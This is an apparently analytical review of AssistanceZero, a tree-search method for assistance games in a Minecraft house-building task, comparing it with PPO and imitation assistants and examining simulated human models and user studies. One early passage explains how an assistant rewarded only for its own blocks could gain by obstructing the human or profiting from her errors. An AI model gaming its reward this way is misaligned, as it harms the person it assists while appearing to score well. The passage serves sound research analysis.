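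None of the variants tests whether the length of the game matters or whether PPO needed more training. The settings listed for the assistant amount to 4.9 million training steps. PPO had 32 million for the easier task of building from a visible plan, and Woodward and colleagues used 150 million for two goals on a tiny grid. Laidlaw and colleagues write that the policy converged to building little or nothing. If so, more of the same training would not have helped, but their results do not show what a much longer run would have produced.

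### Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks

The PPO assistant did not help unless it was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant trained this way no longer solves the assistance game. They warn that it could even be dangerous, because it may benefit from preventing the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

Suppose a wall needs ten more blocks and the human is about to place them. With the shared reward, the pair earns ten points whoever places the blocks, so the assistant adds value only by getting the house built sooner. If it places a block that she would have placed ten steps later, the return rises by 1 − 0.95^10, or 0.40, plus whatever she gains from the time saved. With the altered reward, the assistant earns the full 1 for that block and nothing for the blocks she places, so it can increase its own return by getting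 in her way, even if that delays the house.

When the human places a wrong block and the assistant removes it, the shared rewards of −1 and +1 roughly cancel. An assistant that counts only the rewards from its own actions keeps the +1, so it earns more reward with a human who makes mistakes.

The results for the best variant do not show whether this happened. The human and the assistant together completed slightly more of the house than the human does alone, but the human's own contribution fell from 70.8 to about 66.9 per cent, which could be because the assistant helped or because it got in the way. A stronger learner might use such strategies more, and a high score on the altered reward would not show that it was doing so.

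Woodward and colleagues had dealt with a similar credit problem while keeping the shared reward. In their experiment with fruit, the two networks had a joint value function during training. Each network learned only how much its own action added to or subtracted from that value, so it did not have to predict the reward from its partner's immediate action. Training became more stable, but 64 per cent of the runs still failed, compared with 75 per cent for independent networks.

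A similar idea would be possible in MBAG. The simulator has the plan during training, so the value function could take it as input and predict the human's progress more accurately, while the assistant's policy still worked without it. This would remove some of the noise without changing the objective. None of the 21 variants does this.

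## AssistanceZero: tree search with a learned prediction of the goal

After PPO performed poorly, Laidlaw and colleagues developed AssistanceZero, which separates predicting the house from deciding what to build. It trains a neural network to predict the house plan, and a tree search uses the predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With the same simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best PPO assistant.

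### What AlphaZero has to know

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a 2017 algorithm by Silver and colleagues that plays Go and chess better than any human. AlphaZero combines Monte Carlo tree search with a network that has two outputs. One suggests which moves are worth trying, and the other estimates how well the game will go from a given position, so the search doesn't need random play to evaluate it. After each search, the network trains to imitate the search's choice, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

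To simulate a move, tree search needs the position that follows and the reward the move earns. The rules of chess supply both, but the rules of MBAG only determine how the world changes once both players have chosen their actions. If the assistant simulates placing a stone block, it doesn't know whether the block will earn 1 or lose 1, or what the human will do in the same step, because both depend on the hidden plan the human is following.

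### Four outputs from one network

AssistanceZero's network reads the history of the game so far and has four outputs, called heads:

- the policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- the value head estimates the discounted reward from this point on;
- the goal head gives, for every position in the world, a probability for each of the ten block types;
- the human-action head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

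The heads share six convolutional blocks, which combine information from neighbouring positions, and two memory blocks, which carry information from earlier steps. Each convolution covers a cube five positions wide, so after six blocks the prediction for one position can depend on any other position in the grid.

The goal head replaces the Bayes' rule calculation used in the exact methods. It learns from simulated games, where the true plan serves as the correct answer. The training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose the human has laid three stone blocks along an edge, and in 80 per cent of such cases the plan continues with stone. The best prediction for stone at the next position is then 0.8, the same probability that Bayes' rule would give. The network learns this without a list of goals, and it can make predictions about houses it has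 never seen.

### One simulation, step by step

The tree's nodes are histories, and each branch is a pair of actions, one for each player. A simulation starts from the current history h and picks the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a^R) + c\,\pi(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{b} N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a^R)}.$$

This rule is called PUCT. Q is the action's average result so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, π is the probability the policy head gives it, and c, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search explores. They rescale Q so that the lowest result seen at the node is 0 and the highest is 1. An untried action gets the node's average as its Q.

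Suppose the search has visited a node 36 times, with an average result of 0.55:

| Action | Policy head | Visits | Q | PUCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The search tries B next and may never try C. The UCB1 rule in POMCP would have tried C before returning to A or B, because an untried action has an unlimited bonus. With thousands of possible actions and 100 simulations per move, UCB1 would use every simulation on an untried action. PUCT avoids this by relying on the policy head, but it can miss a good action to which the policy head assigns a low probability.

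In MBAG, the search chooses an action in two stages. It first picks a type of action, such as placing a block or moving up, and then, for placing and breaking, a position and a block type. Without the first stage, the search would rarely explore the few movement actions, because the 11,000 placements far outnumber them.

Next, the search samples an action for the human from the human-action head. With both actions chosen, it can compute the next state from the game's rules.

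The reward is an average over the plans that the goal head considers possible:

$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h').$$

Here h′ is the history after the step. The reward for changing a block depends only on the plan at that position, so the search can avoid summing over all 10^400 plans and use only the goal head's ten probabilities for each position that changes.

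The estimated reward for a human's action depends on whether the goal head's history includes that action, because the action is evidence about the plan. Suppose the goal head gives a position a 0.3 probability of stone, and the human then places stone there, which raises the probability to 0.95. The expected reward for her block is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 under the old prediction and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 under the new one. The second is a reasonable estimate, since she can see the plan.

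The assistant's action reveals nothing about the plan, so the search can score it with the earlier prediction. Suppose the assistant places a block that is right with probability 0.6, and the human's next action is equally likely to raise this probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. With the later prediction, the block would earn 0.8 in half of the simulations and −0.4 in the rest. With the earlier prediction, it earns 0.2 every time. The average is the same, but a search with few simulations benefits from less noise.

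The simulation continues until it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. It adds the history as a new node and runs the network on it to get all four outputs. It then goes back up the path and updates each assistant action's average with the rewards that followed the action plus the value head's estimate for the new node.

After the simulations, the assistant chooses an action with probability proportional to its number of visits raised to the power 1.5. An action with twice as many visits as another is therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be chosen.

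### When a block is worth placing

Take an empty position where the goal head gives stone a probability p. By edit distance, a stone block earns 1 if the plan has stone there and loses 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1.$$

This is positive only if p is above 1/2. Similarly, breaking a block has a positive expected reward only if the block is more likely wrong than right.

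The threshold is almost the same if a player would correct the position later. Suppose the plan for that position becomes clear after ten steps, and one of the players then places or breaks the block accordingly. With a discount factor of 0.95, placing the block now gains 1 − 0.95^10, or 0.40, if it is right, and loses the same amount if the plan has air there. If the plan has another type of block there, the loss is 0.43, because the players have to break the wrong block before placing the right one. The threshold then rises to at most 0.52.

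The threshold would be lower under the rule in the appendix to Laidlaw and colleagues' paper, which gives a block of the wrong type a reward of 0 if the plan has some other block in that position. Suppose the goal head assigns probabilities of 0.4 to stone, 0.35 to wood and 0.25 to air. Placing stone has an expected reward of −0.2 by edit distance, but 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 under the appendix's rule, so under that rule the assistant should place the stone even though it is probably wrong.

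Placing the block may not be the best action even when its expected reward is positive. The assistant can take only one action per step, and it may be more certain about a block elsewhere. Waiting can also be useful, because the human's next actions may show what belongs in that position. The search accounts for both possibilities, but only as far as it looks ahead.

### Five training signals

For each step of recorded play, the training loss is

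$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \lambda_1 D_{KL}\big(\pi^{MCTS} \,\|\, \pi\big) + \lambda_2 \big(\hat V - G\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(\theta \mid h) \\ & + \lambda_4 D_{KL}\big(\hat p(\theta \mid h) \,\|\, \hat p_{old}(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a^H \mid h). \end{aligned}$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, and G is the discounted reward that the pair actually collected from that step on.

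| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Makes the policy head imitate the search |
| 2 | 0.01 | Makes the value head predict the reward still to come |
| 3 | 3 | Makes the goal head predict the true plan |
| 4 | Rises from 0 to 30 | Keeps the goal head close to its earlier predictions |
| 5 | 1 | Makes the human-action head predict what she did |

The goal head learns directly from the plan, and the reward enters only through the second term. G includes the rewards from both players' actions, so AssistanceZero keeps the objective of the assistance game. PPO, by contrast, became slightly helpful only when it was rewarded for the assistant's blocks alone.

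Laidlaw and colleagues added the fourth term because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. This probably happened because the network trains on only a few hundred houses at a time, so it can learn to recognize them instead of learning how houses are built. In each iteration, 256 games run in parallel for 64 steps and then pause while the network trains on steps drawn from the last 16 iterations. These iterations cover 1,024 steps of each game, which is less than one full game of 1,500.

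The fourth term compares the current prediction with the one the network made when the step was first played. Suppose the network then assigned stone and wood a probability of 0.5 each at some position, and the plan has stone there. If the network could adjust this one prediction freely, the third term alone would push the probability of stone to 1. With the final weights of 3 on the third term and 30 on the fourth, the two together push it only to about 0.55. The network can still learn a pattern that many houses share over the iterations, because later predictions start from the improved ones.

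Without the fourth term, the assistant built 18.1 ± 5.1 per cent of the house, down from 25.2 ± 4.6 per cent with it. The difference of 7.1 points is barely larger than the combined margin of error of about 6.9 points. The term probably helps, but these results don't establish by how much.

Removing the memory blocks had a much clearer effect. Without them, the assistant's contribution was −0.6 ± 5.2 per cent, and the human took 192 actions instead of 154. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this because the assistant has to infer the plan from past actions. PPO had gained nothing from memory, probably because it never learned to draw conclusions from the past.

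### Results with the imitation-based human

The evaluation used the same 1,000 games with unseen houses as the tests of PPO:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 ± 1.0% | 200 ± 3 | – |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1 ± 0.9% | 191 ± 3 | 7.2 ± 1.0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 ± 0.9% | 158 ± 3 | 27.0 ± 1.5% |
| AssistanceZero, search off | 80.2 ± 0.9% | 158 ± 3 | 27.3 ± 1.3% |

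With AssistanceZero, the simulated human took 42 fewer actions than she did alone, and the pair completed more of the house. She took 30 per cent fewer actions for each percentage point of the house completed.

Her own share fell from 70.8 to 52.8 per cent with the assistant, so about two thirds of the assistant's 27 per cent replaced work she would have done herself. Saving her work is part of the purpose, but because of this overlap the assistant's share alone is a poor measure of progress.

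In the last row, the assistant samples its actions directly from the policy head, without search. It does just as well as with search, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during the game. By the end of training, the policy head had learned what the search could contribute. The assistant therefore needs only one run of the network per move, and the instructions on PyPI recommend this setting for computers without a graphics processor.

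A longer search during play might still improve on the policy head. The evaluations used only 20 simulations per move, about as many as an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti can run in real time, while training used 100.

### Where the improvement comes from

AssistanceZero also used far more computation in training than PPO. It played 500 iterations of 64 steps in 256 games, or 8.2 million steps, compared with 4.9 million for PPO. Each step involved 100 simulations, which typically run the network once each, so AssistanceZero ran its network about 800 million times to choose actions, whereas PPO needs only one run per step. Laidlaw and colleagues do not state their hardware or training time. Turning off the search at test time makes the comparison fair in computation during the game, but not during training.

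The length of training is also somewhat uncertain. The example commands on PyPI load a checkpoint numbered 2,000, but the paper lists 500 iterations. The checkpoint number may count units smaller than iterations. If it counts iterations, the released assistant trained for four times as long as the paper's settings imply.

The experiments also don't separate the two main changes from PPO, which are predicting the plan and searching with the prediction. Adding a goal prediction to PPO did not help, but PPO had no way to use it when choosing actions. The published comparisons don't include a simpler assistant that uses the trained goal head without search, placing the nearby block with the highest probability whenever that probability exceeds 1/2. If such an assistant also built about 27 per cent of the house, the prediction would account for most of the improvement over PPO, and tree search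 would be a computationally heavy way of using it.

### Predicting the plan block by block

The goal head predicts each position separately, so a single set of predictions cannot represent how blocks depend on each other. Suppose a wall of ten blocks is equally likely to be all stone or all wood. The goal head gives stone a probability of 0.5 at each position. Sampling each position independently from these predictions would produce a wall of a single material only once in 512 draws on average.

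Predicting each position separately does less harm in MBAG than one might expect, because the reward is a sum over positions, and the expected value of a sum depends only on the separate probabilities, even when the blocks are related. The network can still use the history to account for related blocks. Once the human places one stone block, it can raise the probability of stone at the other nine positions. This also happens inside the search, because the network makes new predictions after every simulated human action.

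An episode on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page suggests that the network learns such connections. The assistant had built the stone walls one block too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

If the goal head and the human-action head were both exact, predicting the plan block by block would therefore lose nothing in this game. That would change if the reward depended on combinations of blocks, for example if the players were rewarded only for finished walls, because the expected reward for a wall would depend on the joint probability that all its blocks were right.

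POMCP would have more trouble with separate predictions, because it starts each simulation by sampling a complete goal. It would sample houses with jumbled walls and then have to simulate how a human would build them. Sampling from a list of real houses would avoid this, but the list would not include a new house, and fewer of the listed houses would match the human's work as she kept building.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, had also trained a network to predict hidden information for use in a search. They studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Their network is autoregressive, meaning it predicts hidden items one at a time and takes its earlier predictions into account. It can therefore represent dependencies between items that AssistanceZero's goal head cannot.

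In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues could also run the search with exact beliefs and measure the loss from approximating them. Search with learned beliefs achieved 55 to 91 per cent of the improvement from exact search, with 4.6 to 35.8 times less computation. Laidlaw and colleagues report no such figure for MBAG.

### Errors that more simulations do not remove

With a fixed human model, POMCP's value estimates approach the correct values as the number of simulations grows. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee, because the network predicts part of the game it searches. If the goal head wrongly gives stone a probability of 0.7, the search will still use that probability after a million simulations, and only further training can correct it.

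MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, also plans with a learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it is designed for settings where the player sees the full state and an action always leads to the same next state. Neither condition holds for an assistant, since the human's plan is hidden and the human may take any of several actions. Unlike MuZero, AssistanceZero doesn't have to learn the effect of the two players' actions, because it computes this from the game's rules.

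The search is also shallow. Suppose all 20 simulations start with the same assistant action, and the human has ten equally likely responses. About nine of the simulations will stop at a response that is new to the search, and the other eleven can go only a little further. If the simulations are split among several assistant actions, the search is even shallower. The assistant's information about the later game therefore comes almost entirely from the value head.

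The discount factor of 0.95 gives little weight to distant rewards in a game that can last 1,500 steps. A reward 20 steps away counts for 36 per cent of its full value, and one 100 steps away for 0.6 per cent. An assistant trained this way has almost no incentive to learn about parts of the house that the human will reach much later.

Finally, AssistanceZero looks for a best response to one fixed human model, so even a perfect solution could fall short of the joint optimum.

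### Why nobody can say how far it is from optimal

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe AssistanceZero as "empirically performant" and note that learning to play assistance games provably optimally remains an open problem. For MBAG, Laidlaw and colleagues report neither the value of the best response nor the oracle value. The 79.8 per cent figure shows that AssistanceZero is better than PPO, but without those values we can't tell how much a better algorithm could gain.

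The published results put only a loose bound on AssistanceZero's loss of optimality. An AlphaZero builder that can see the plan completes 97 per cent of the house in five minutes and essentially all of it in ten, so an assistant that knew the plan could finish almost every house. With the plan hidden, the best response to the simulated human would complete between 80 and 100 per cent if it aimed for completion. The algorithm could account for none, some or all of the 20 points that AssistanceZero misses, and the difficulty of guessing what the human wants would account for the rest.

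Also, AssistanceZero maximizes the discounted reward, not these percentages. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report that reward, which depends mostly on how fast the house grows. An upper bound on it is easy to calculate but nearly useless. An assistant that placed a correct block in every step would earn 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the average house takes about 280 correct actions, as the results without an assistant suggest, then 27 per cent of it is about 76 blocks. Spread evenly over 1,500 steps, those blocks would earn a discounted reward of only about 1.

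A better comparison would be an assistant that sees the plan, trained with the same human model and tested on the same houses. Its discounted reward would estimate the oracle value and narrow the range considerably, though it would not be a strict upper bound because that assistant's training could also fall short. One could also measure AssistanceZero's own loss directly by running it on a version of MBAG shrunk to a small wall with a dozen possible plans, where an exact POMDP solver can find the best response. The loss might be different in the full game.

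The goal head's predictions can be compared with the exact posterior even at full size, because training uses a finite list of houses drawn from the 2,586 in the data set. After every action, a program could compute that posterior by running the human model once for each house on the list and applying Bayes' rule.

However, the optimum in this comparison would depend on the prior. If the prior is the training list, the best assistant identifies the house from the human's first few blocks and builds the rest from memory, but it could not help with a new house. Laidlaw and colleagues added the fourth loss term to prevent this memorizing, so they deliberately steered their algorithm away from the optimum for the training list. The prior that matters covers all the houses people might want to build, and no one can write it down. The test houses are a sample from that prior, which is enough to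 compare two assistants but not to calculate the best possible one.

### Reuse and alternatives

Laidlaw and colleagues describe AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach to solving assistance games. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a later paper on when an AI agent should defer to human oversight, describes it the same way but does not test the claim.

The company Gensyn has built an open-source Minecraft assistant on the same method. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the assistant starts with little knowledge beyond the game's commands, and the recording of each game is used to train an updated version. Training on these recordings would remove the need for a simulated human. The finished house could also supply the correct answers for the goal head, since it shows what the plan was. But a single user produces far fewer games than a simulator. The announcement gives no performance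 results, so it is not evidence that the method works under these conditions.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) presents BRACE, a system that sets how far to mix its own control with the user's. It trains its belief about the goal together with its policy, so that the system's performance shapes both. AssistanceZero instead trains its goal head with a separate loss that rewards accuracy on every block, including blocks that make no difference to what the assistant should do next. Joint training can concentrate on the distinctions that matter for the task, but it brings back some of the difficulty that AssistanceZero was meant to avoid, since the belief again depends on a signal from performance.

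AssistanceZero also has to know the true plan of every training house. Outside a simulator, nobody may have recorded what the user wanted. *MindZero* trains a language model to infer goals without such labels. The model proposes several complete goals $m_i$ with probabilities $q_i$, and its reward is

$$\sum_i q_i \log\big(P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big) - \sum_i q_i \log q_i,$$

where P(a | m) is the probability that a planner or another language model assigns to the person's observed actions if m is her goal. Suppose there are two candidate goals, for which the product of likelihood and prior is 0.03 and 0.01. The reward is highest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which are the ones Bayes' rule gives. If it put everything on the first goal, the reward would fall from −3.22 to −3.51.

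Each of MindZero's hypotheses is a complete goal, so it keeps the connections between the goal's parts. Its accuracy depends on a good model of how people act for a given goal, and on whether the true goal is among the few it proposes. It also makes less use of its uncertainty than AssistanceZero, because its assistant acts as it would for one goal or another, in proportion to the goals' probabilities, and does not plan for what it may learn later. The tests used simulated households and a grid world where the goal was to bring two blocks of particular colors together. They did not include MBAG, so they don't show which way of learning the goal works better for building houses.

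## Human models and tests with real people

AssistanceZero's results so far come from games with the same kind of simulated human it trained with. A real person may build in a different order, make different mistakes or react differently to help, and the assistant may then misread their actions. A better solver does not prevent this, because it only fits the assistant more closely to the simulated human.

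### What a wrong model of the partner costs

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show why such errors matter more in cooperation than in competition. In the competitive game, an AI that assumes a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an AI that assumes a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets 1, the worst possible outcome, when the partner makes a mistake.

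Carroll and colleagues tested agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and serve the soup. Some agents trained only with other AI agents, while others trained with a clone, a network that imitates recorded human play. The researchers recorded about 16 two-player games in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to build this clone and the other half to build a second clone, which served as the test partner.

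Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but far worse with the test partner. Agents trained with the clone did much better with that partner. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent, and the clone-trained agents again scored higher overall (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), though by a smaller margin. They were ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the best alternative in the other two.

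In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues could also compute a nearly optimal plan for a given partner. The planner did well with an exact model of the test partner but got stuck in loops when it planned with the training clone instead. To keep the computation manageable, the planner's model allowed the partner only one action in each situation, which probably left the planner unprepared for any other action. The reinforcement learning agents, which had trained with a clone that acted partly at random, handled the same model error better.

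### Three ways to simulate a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for MBAG. Two are reward-based, one using PPO and the other AlphaZero, and need no human data. Each learned to build a visible plan alone. The PPO model received a bonus for varied behavior, which makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational.

Three of the human models were trained by behavior cloning, which imitates recorded play. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In nine games, the person built alone. In the other nine, an experienced player who could not see the plan helped, and the two could communicate only through their actions in the game. One model was trained on the solo games, one on the games with help, and one, BC-combined, on all 18.

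A network can easily memorize so few recordings. To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues randomly swapped block types during training, so that a stone wall might become a wooden one, and also switched off random parts of the network. They gave the clones a memory too, which lets one clone imitate both fast and slow builders, because the game so far shows which kind of person it is imitating.

The last three models use piKL, which combines a clone with tree search. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and applied it to games such as chess and Go. The simulated human can see the plan, so the search can take into account which blocks earn a reward. The search uses the same PUCT rule as AssistanceZero, with the clone's probabilities in place of the policy head's.

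The constant c in that rule decides how closely piKL follows the clone. Choosing an action lowers its PUCT score, so after N simulations the scores of all the actions are roughly equal. If α is their common value, the share of simulations that go to action a is about

$$\pi(a) \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{\pi_{BC}(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)},$$

where $\pi_{BC}$ is the clone's probability and α takes the value that makes the shares add up to 1. This is also the policy that maximizes the average Q-value minus a penalty for departing from the clone.

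Suppose the clone waits 90 per cent of the time and places a correct block 10 per cent of the time, and the rescaled Q-values are 0 for waiting and 1 for placing the block. With 100 simulations, the probability of placing the block rises to 91 per cent at c = 1, 32 per cent at c = 10 and 14 per cent at c = 30. Even the rise to 14 per cent matters over a long game, because it means 40 per cent more blocks.

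Laidlaw and colleagues used c = 30. The piKL human model's search treats the assistant as inactive, so it never selects an action because of what the assistant might learn from it. Any teaching has to come from patterns that the clone learned from the recordings.

### Prediction and building speed

To measure how well each model predicts people, Laidlaw and colleagues used cross-entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t),$$

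where $p(a_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the action that the person actually took. Lower values are better. They tested the clones and the piKL models on recordings left out of their training. They also measured how much of a house each model builds alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with help | House after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
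| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| BC-combined | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL-combined | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the clone typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for piKL-combined and 0.1 per cent for AlphaZero. The PPO model predicted people worse than random guessing among the game's 12,107 usable actions, which would score 9.4. The PPO model often assigns nearly all the probability to one efficient next step, and people often do something else.

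BC-combined predicts single actions best but builds too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the slow building to compounding errors. After a small mistake, the model is in a situation unlike any in its training recordings, where it is more likely to make another. The search in piKL counteracts this by favoring actions that bring the house closer to the plan.

piKL's building speed closely matches that of humans partly because c was tuned. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values of c and chose 30 because it combined a fairly low cross-entropy with a human-like speed. With c = 10, piKL-combined built 82 per cent of the house in ten minutes but predicted people less well (cross-entropy 2.28). With c = 50, it predicted them slightly better (1.91) but built only 65 per cent. All these measurements come from a handful of people.

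### Cross-play

Neither measure shows which model produces the best assistant. To find out, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models, then ran a cross-play test in which every assistant played 100 games with every model. An assistant that has merely adapted to the quirks of the model it trained with should do worse with the others.

Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, both in how much of the house the pair completed and in how many actions the assistant saved the human. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL-combined for their remaining experiments because it predicted people well, built at about their speed and produced an assistant that also worked with other models.

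The test somewhat favors piKL. Six of the eight simulated humans learned from the same 18 recordings, so an assistant trained with one of them plays most of its test games with closely related models.

Stronger evidence that cross-play predicts success with real people comes from chat assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small language model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model with instructions to play a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages from real users. Other language models scored the resulting conversations from 0 to 100:

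| Simulated user in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants perform almost equally well when tested with the role-playing user, and differ only when tested with the other simulators. They also differed in a study with 283 people who worked on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6 per cent of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1 per cent against the untrained assistant and 57.3 per cent against the one trained with the role-playing user.

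Using a larger language model to play the user did not significantly improve the assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better one. As in MBAG, human data helped more than a more capable simulated human did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) concludes that role-playing models create an "easy mode" for the agents they test. It found that only 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 15.3 per cent of real customers' messages.

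A simulated person may be good enough when her role is simple. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), the human's role is to follow the assistant's instructions. For one assistant, results with simulated humans agreed with results from real participants about as well as the participants' results agreed with each other. The human's role in an assistance game is harder to imitate, because the assistant has to infer her goal from her actions.

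### Assistants that learn by imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues used piKL-combined to simulate the human when they compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation, as many commercial AI assistants do at first.

The pretrained assistant resembles autocomplete. BC-combined built houses in 10,000 simulated games, and a network learned to predict its actions without seeing the plan. When used as an assistant, the network takes the actions it expects from the human, with a setting that makes likely actions even more likely. For example, if it predicts a movement with probability 0.6 and placing a stone block with probability 0.4, it moves 79 per cent of the time.

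The fine-tuned assistant starts from this network and then learns to imitate the expert in the nine recorded games where the expert helped. This second step corresponds to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a language model learns from examples of good answers.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 ± 0.8% | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8 ± 0.7% | 240 ± 4 | 2.3 ± 0.5% |
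| Fine-tuned | 90.4 ± 0.7% | 241 ± 4 | 2.9 ± 0.3% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 ± 2.4% | 179 ± 11 | 26.0 ± 3.3% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human 66 actions, or 27 per cent, while the imitators saved four or five. AssistanceZero's wider margins of error suggest that its figures come from about 100 games instead of the stated 1,000, but the difference in actions saved is far too large to be due to chance.

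The comparison is less even than it appears in the table because AssistanceZero had trained with piKL-combined, the human model used in the test. The pretrained assistant had learned from BC-combined, which builds much more slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but they judged each one by how the assistant performed with BC-combined.

Imitation also had far less data, with few examples of expert help in its nine games, while AssistanceZero practised for millions of steps. A designer with only 18 recordings would still do better with AssistanceZero, since it can use them to generate unlimited practice. The results do not show how well imitation would work with thousands of expert games.

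Commercial assistants usually go through a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues give three reasons for leaving it out:

- RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent, but MBAG has two players.
- Its comparisons usually concern a single response. More than half of the assistant's actions in MBAG are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.
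- With language models, fine-tuning alone often comes close to the results of RLHF.

The second reason shows that single actions are a poor unit for comparison, but people could compare clips of several seconds instead. The third depends on the huge amount of text a language model has already learned from. Fine-tuning in MBAG did not start from comparable pretraining, so feedback might have improved the assistant considerably. The results therefore show that AssistanceZero outperforms imitation with little expert data, but how it compares with RLHF is unknown.

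### Sixteen people build houses

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero with real players instead of its training partner. They gave each of 16 participants a different house from the test set. After a practice round alone, each participant built the same house four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. None of the helpers could see the plan, and the expert had never seen the houses before.

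Comparing each participant's own results across conditions controls for differences in skill and house size. However, people get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, so the order of the four conditions followed a Latin square, in which each condition comes first, second, third and last equally often. Participants did not know which helper they had.

On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave these average ratings for helpfulness, with 90 per cent confidence intervals:

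| Helper | Rating |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned assistant | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

AssistanceZero thus closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided t-test, p < 0.05). For this comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues divided each participant's action count by the number she needed alone, so that large houses would not dominate the average.

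The ratings are the clearer result because the intervals for the two AI assistants are far apart. The test on actions is one-sided, meaning it checks only whether the assistant saves work, so it requires less evidence than the usual two-sided test. Participants also knew their house well by the time they had a helper. Someone building a house for the first time might pause more and change more blocks, which would give the assistant different evidence about the plan.

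The expert's rating shows that a helper without access to the plan can do better than AssistanceZero. The study does not establish why AssistanceZero did worse. It may have found a poor policy for its human model, or the model may have differed too much from the participants.

### Learning from corrections

Participants were especially impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, such as the correction to stone walls that were a block too high. It does this because it treats the human's actions as evidence about the plan, not because Laidlaw and colleagues programmed the behavior. The strength of that evidence depends on the human model.

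Suppose the assistant has built a wall four blocks high and gives that height a probability of 0.7, against 0.3 for three blocks. The human then breaks a block in the top row. Assume she does this with probability 0.2 if the row is wrong, and with probability 0.01 by mistake if it is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the row belongs there falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.01}{0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.10.$$

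Breaking another block in the row now has an expected reward of about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the assistant should remove the rest.

If the human model makes such mistakes with probability 0.1, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.54 after one broken block, and the assistant should leave the row alone. After a second, it falls to 0.37, and the assistant should help remove the rest. If the model never makes mistakes, the assistant will tear down a correct row after one slip of the mouse.

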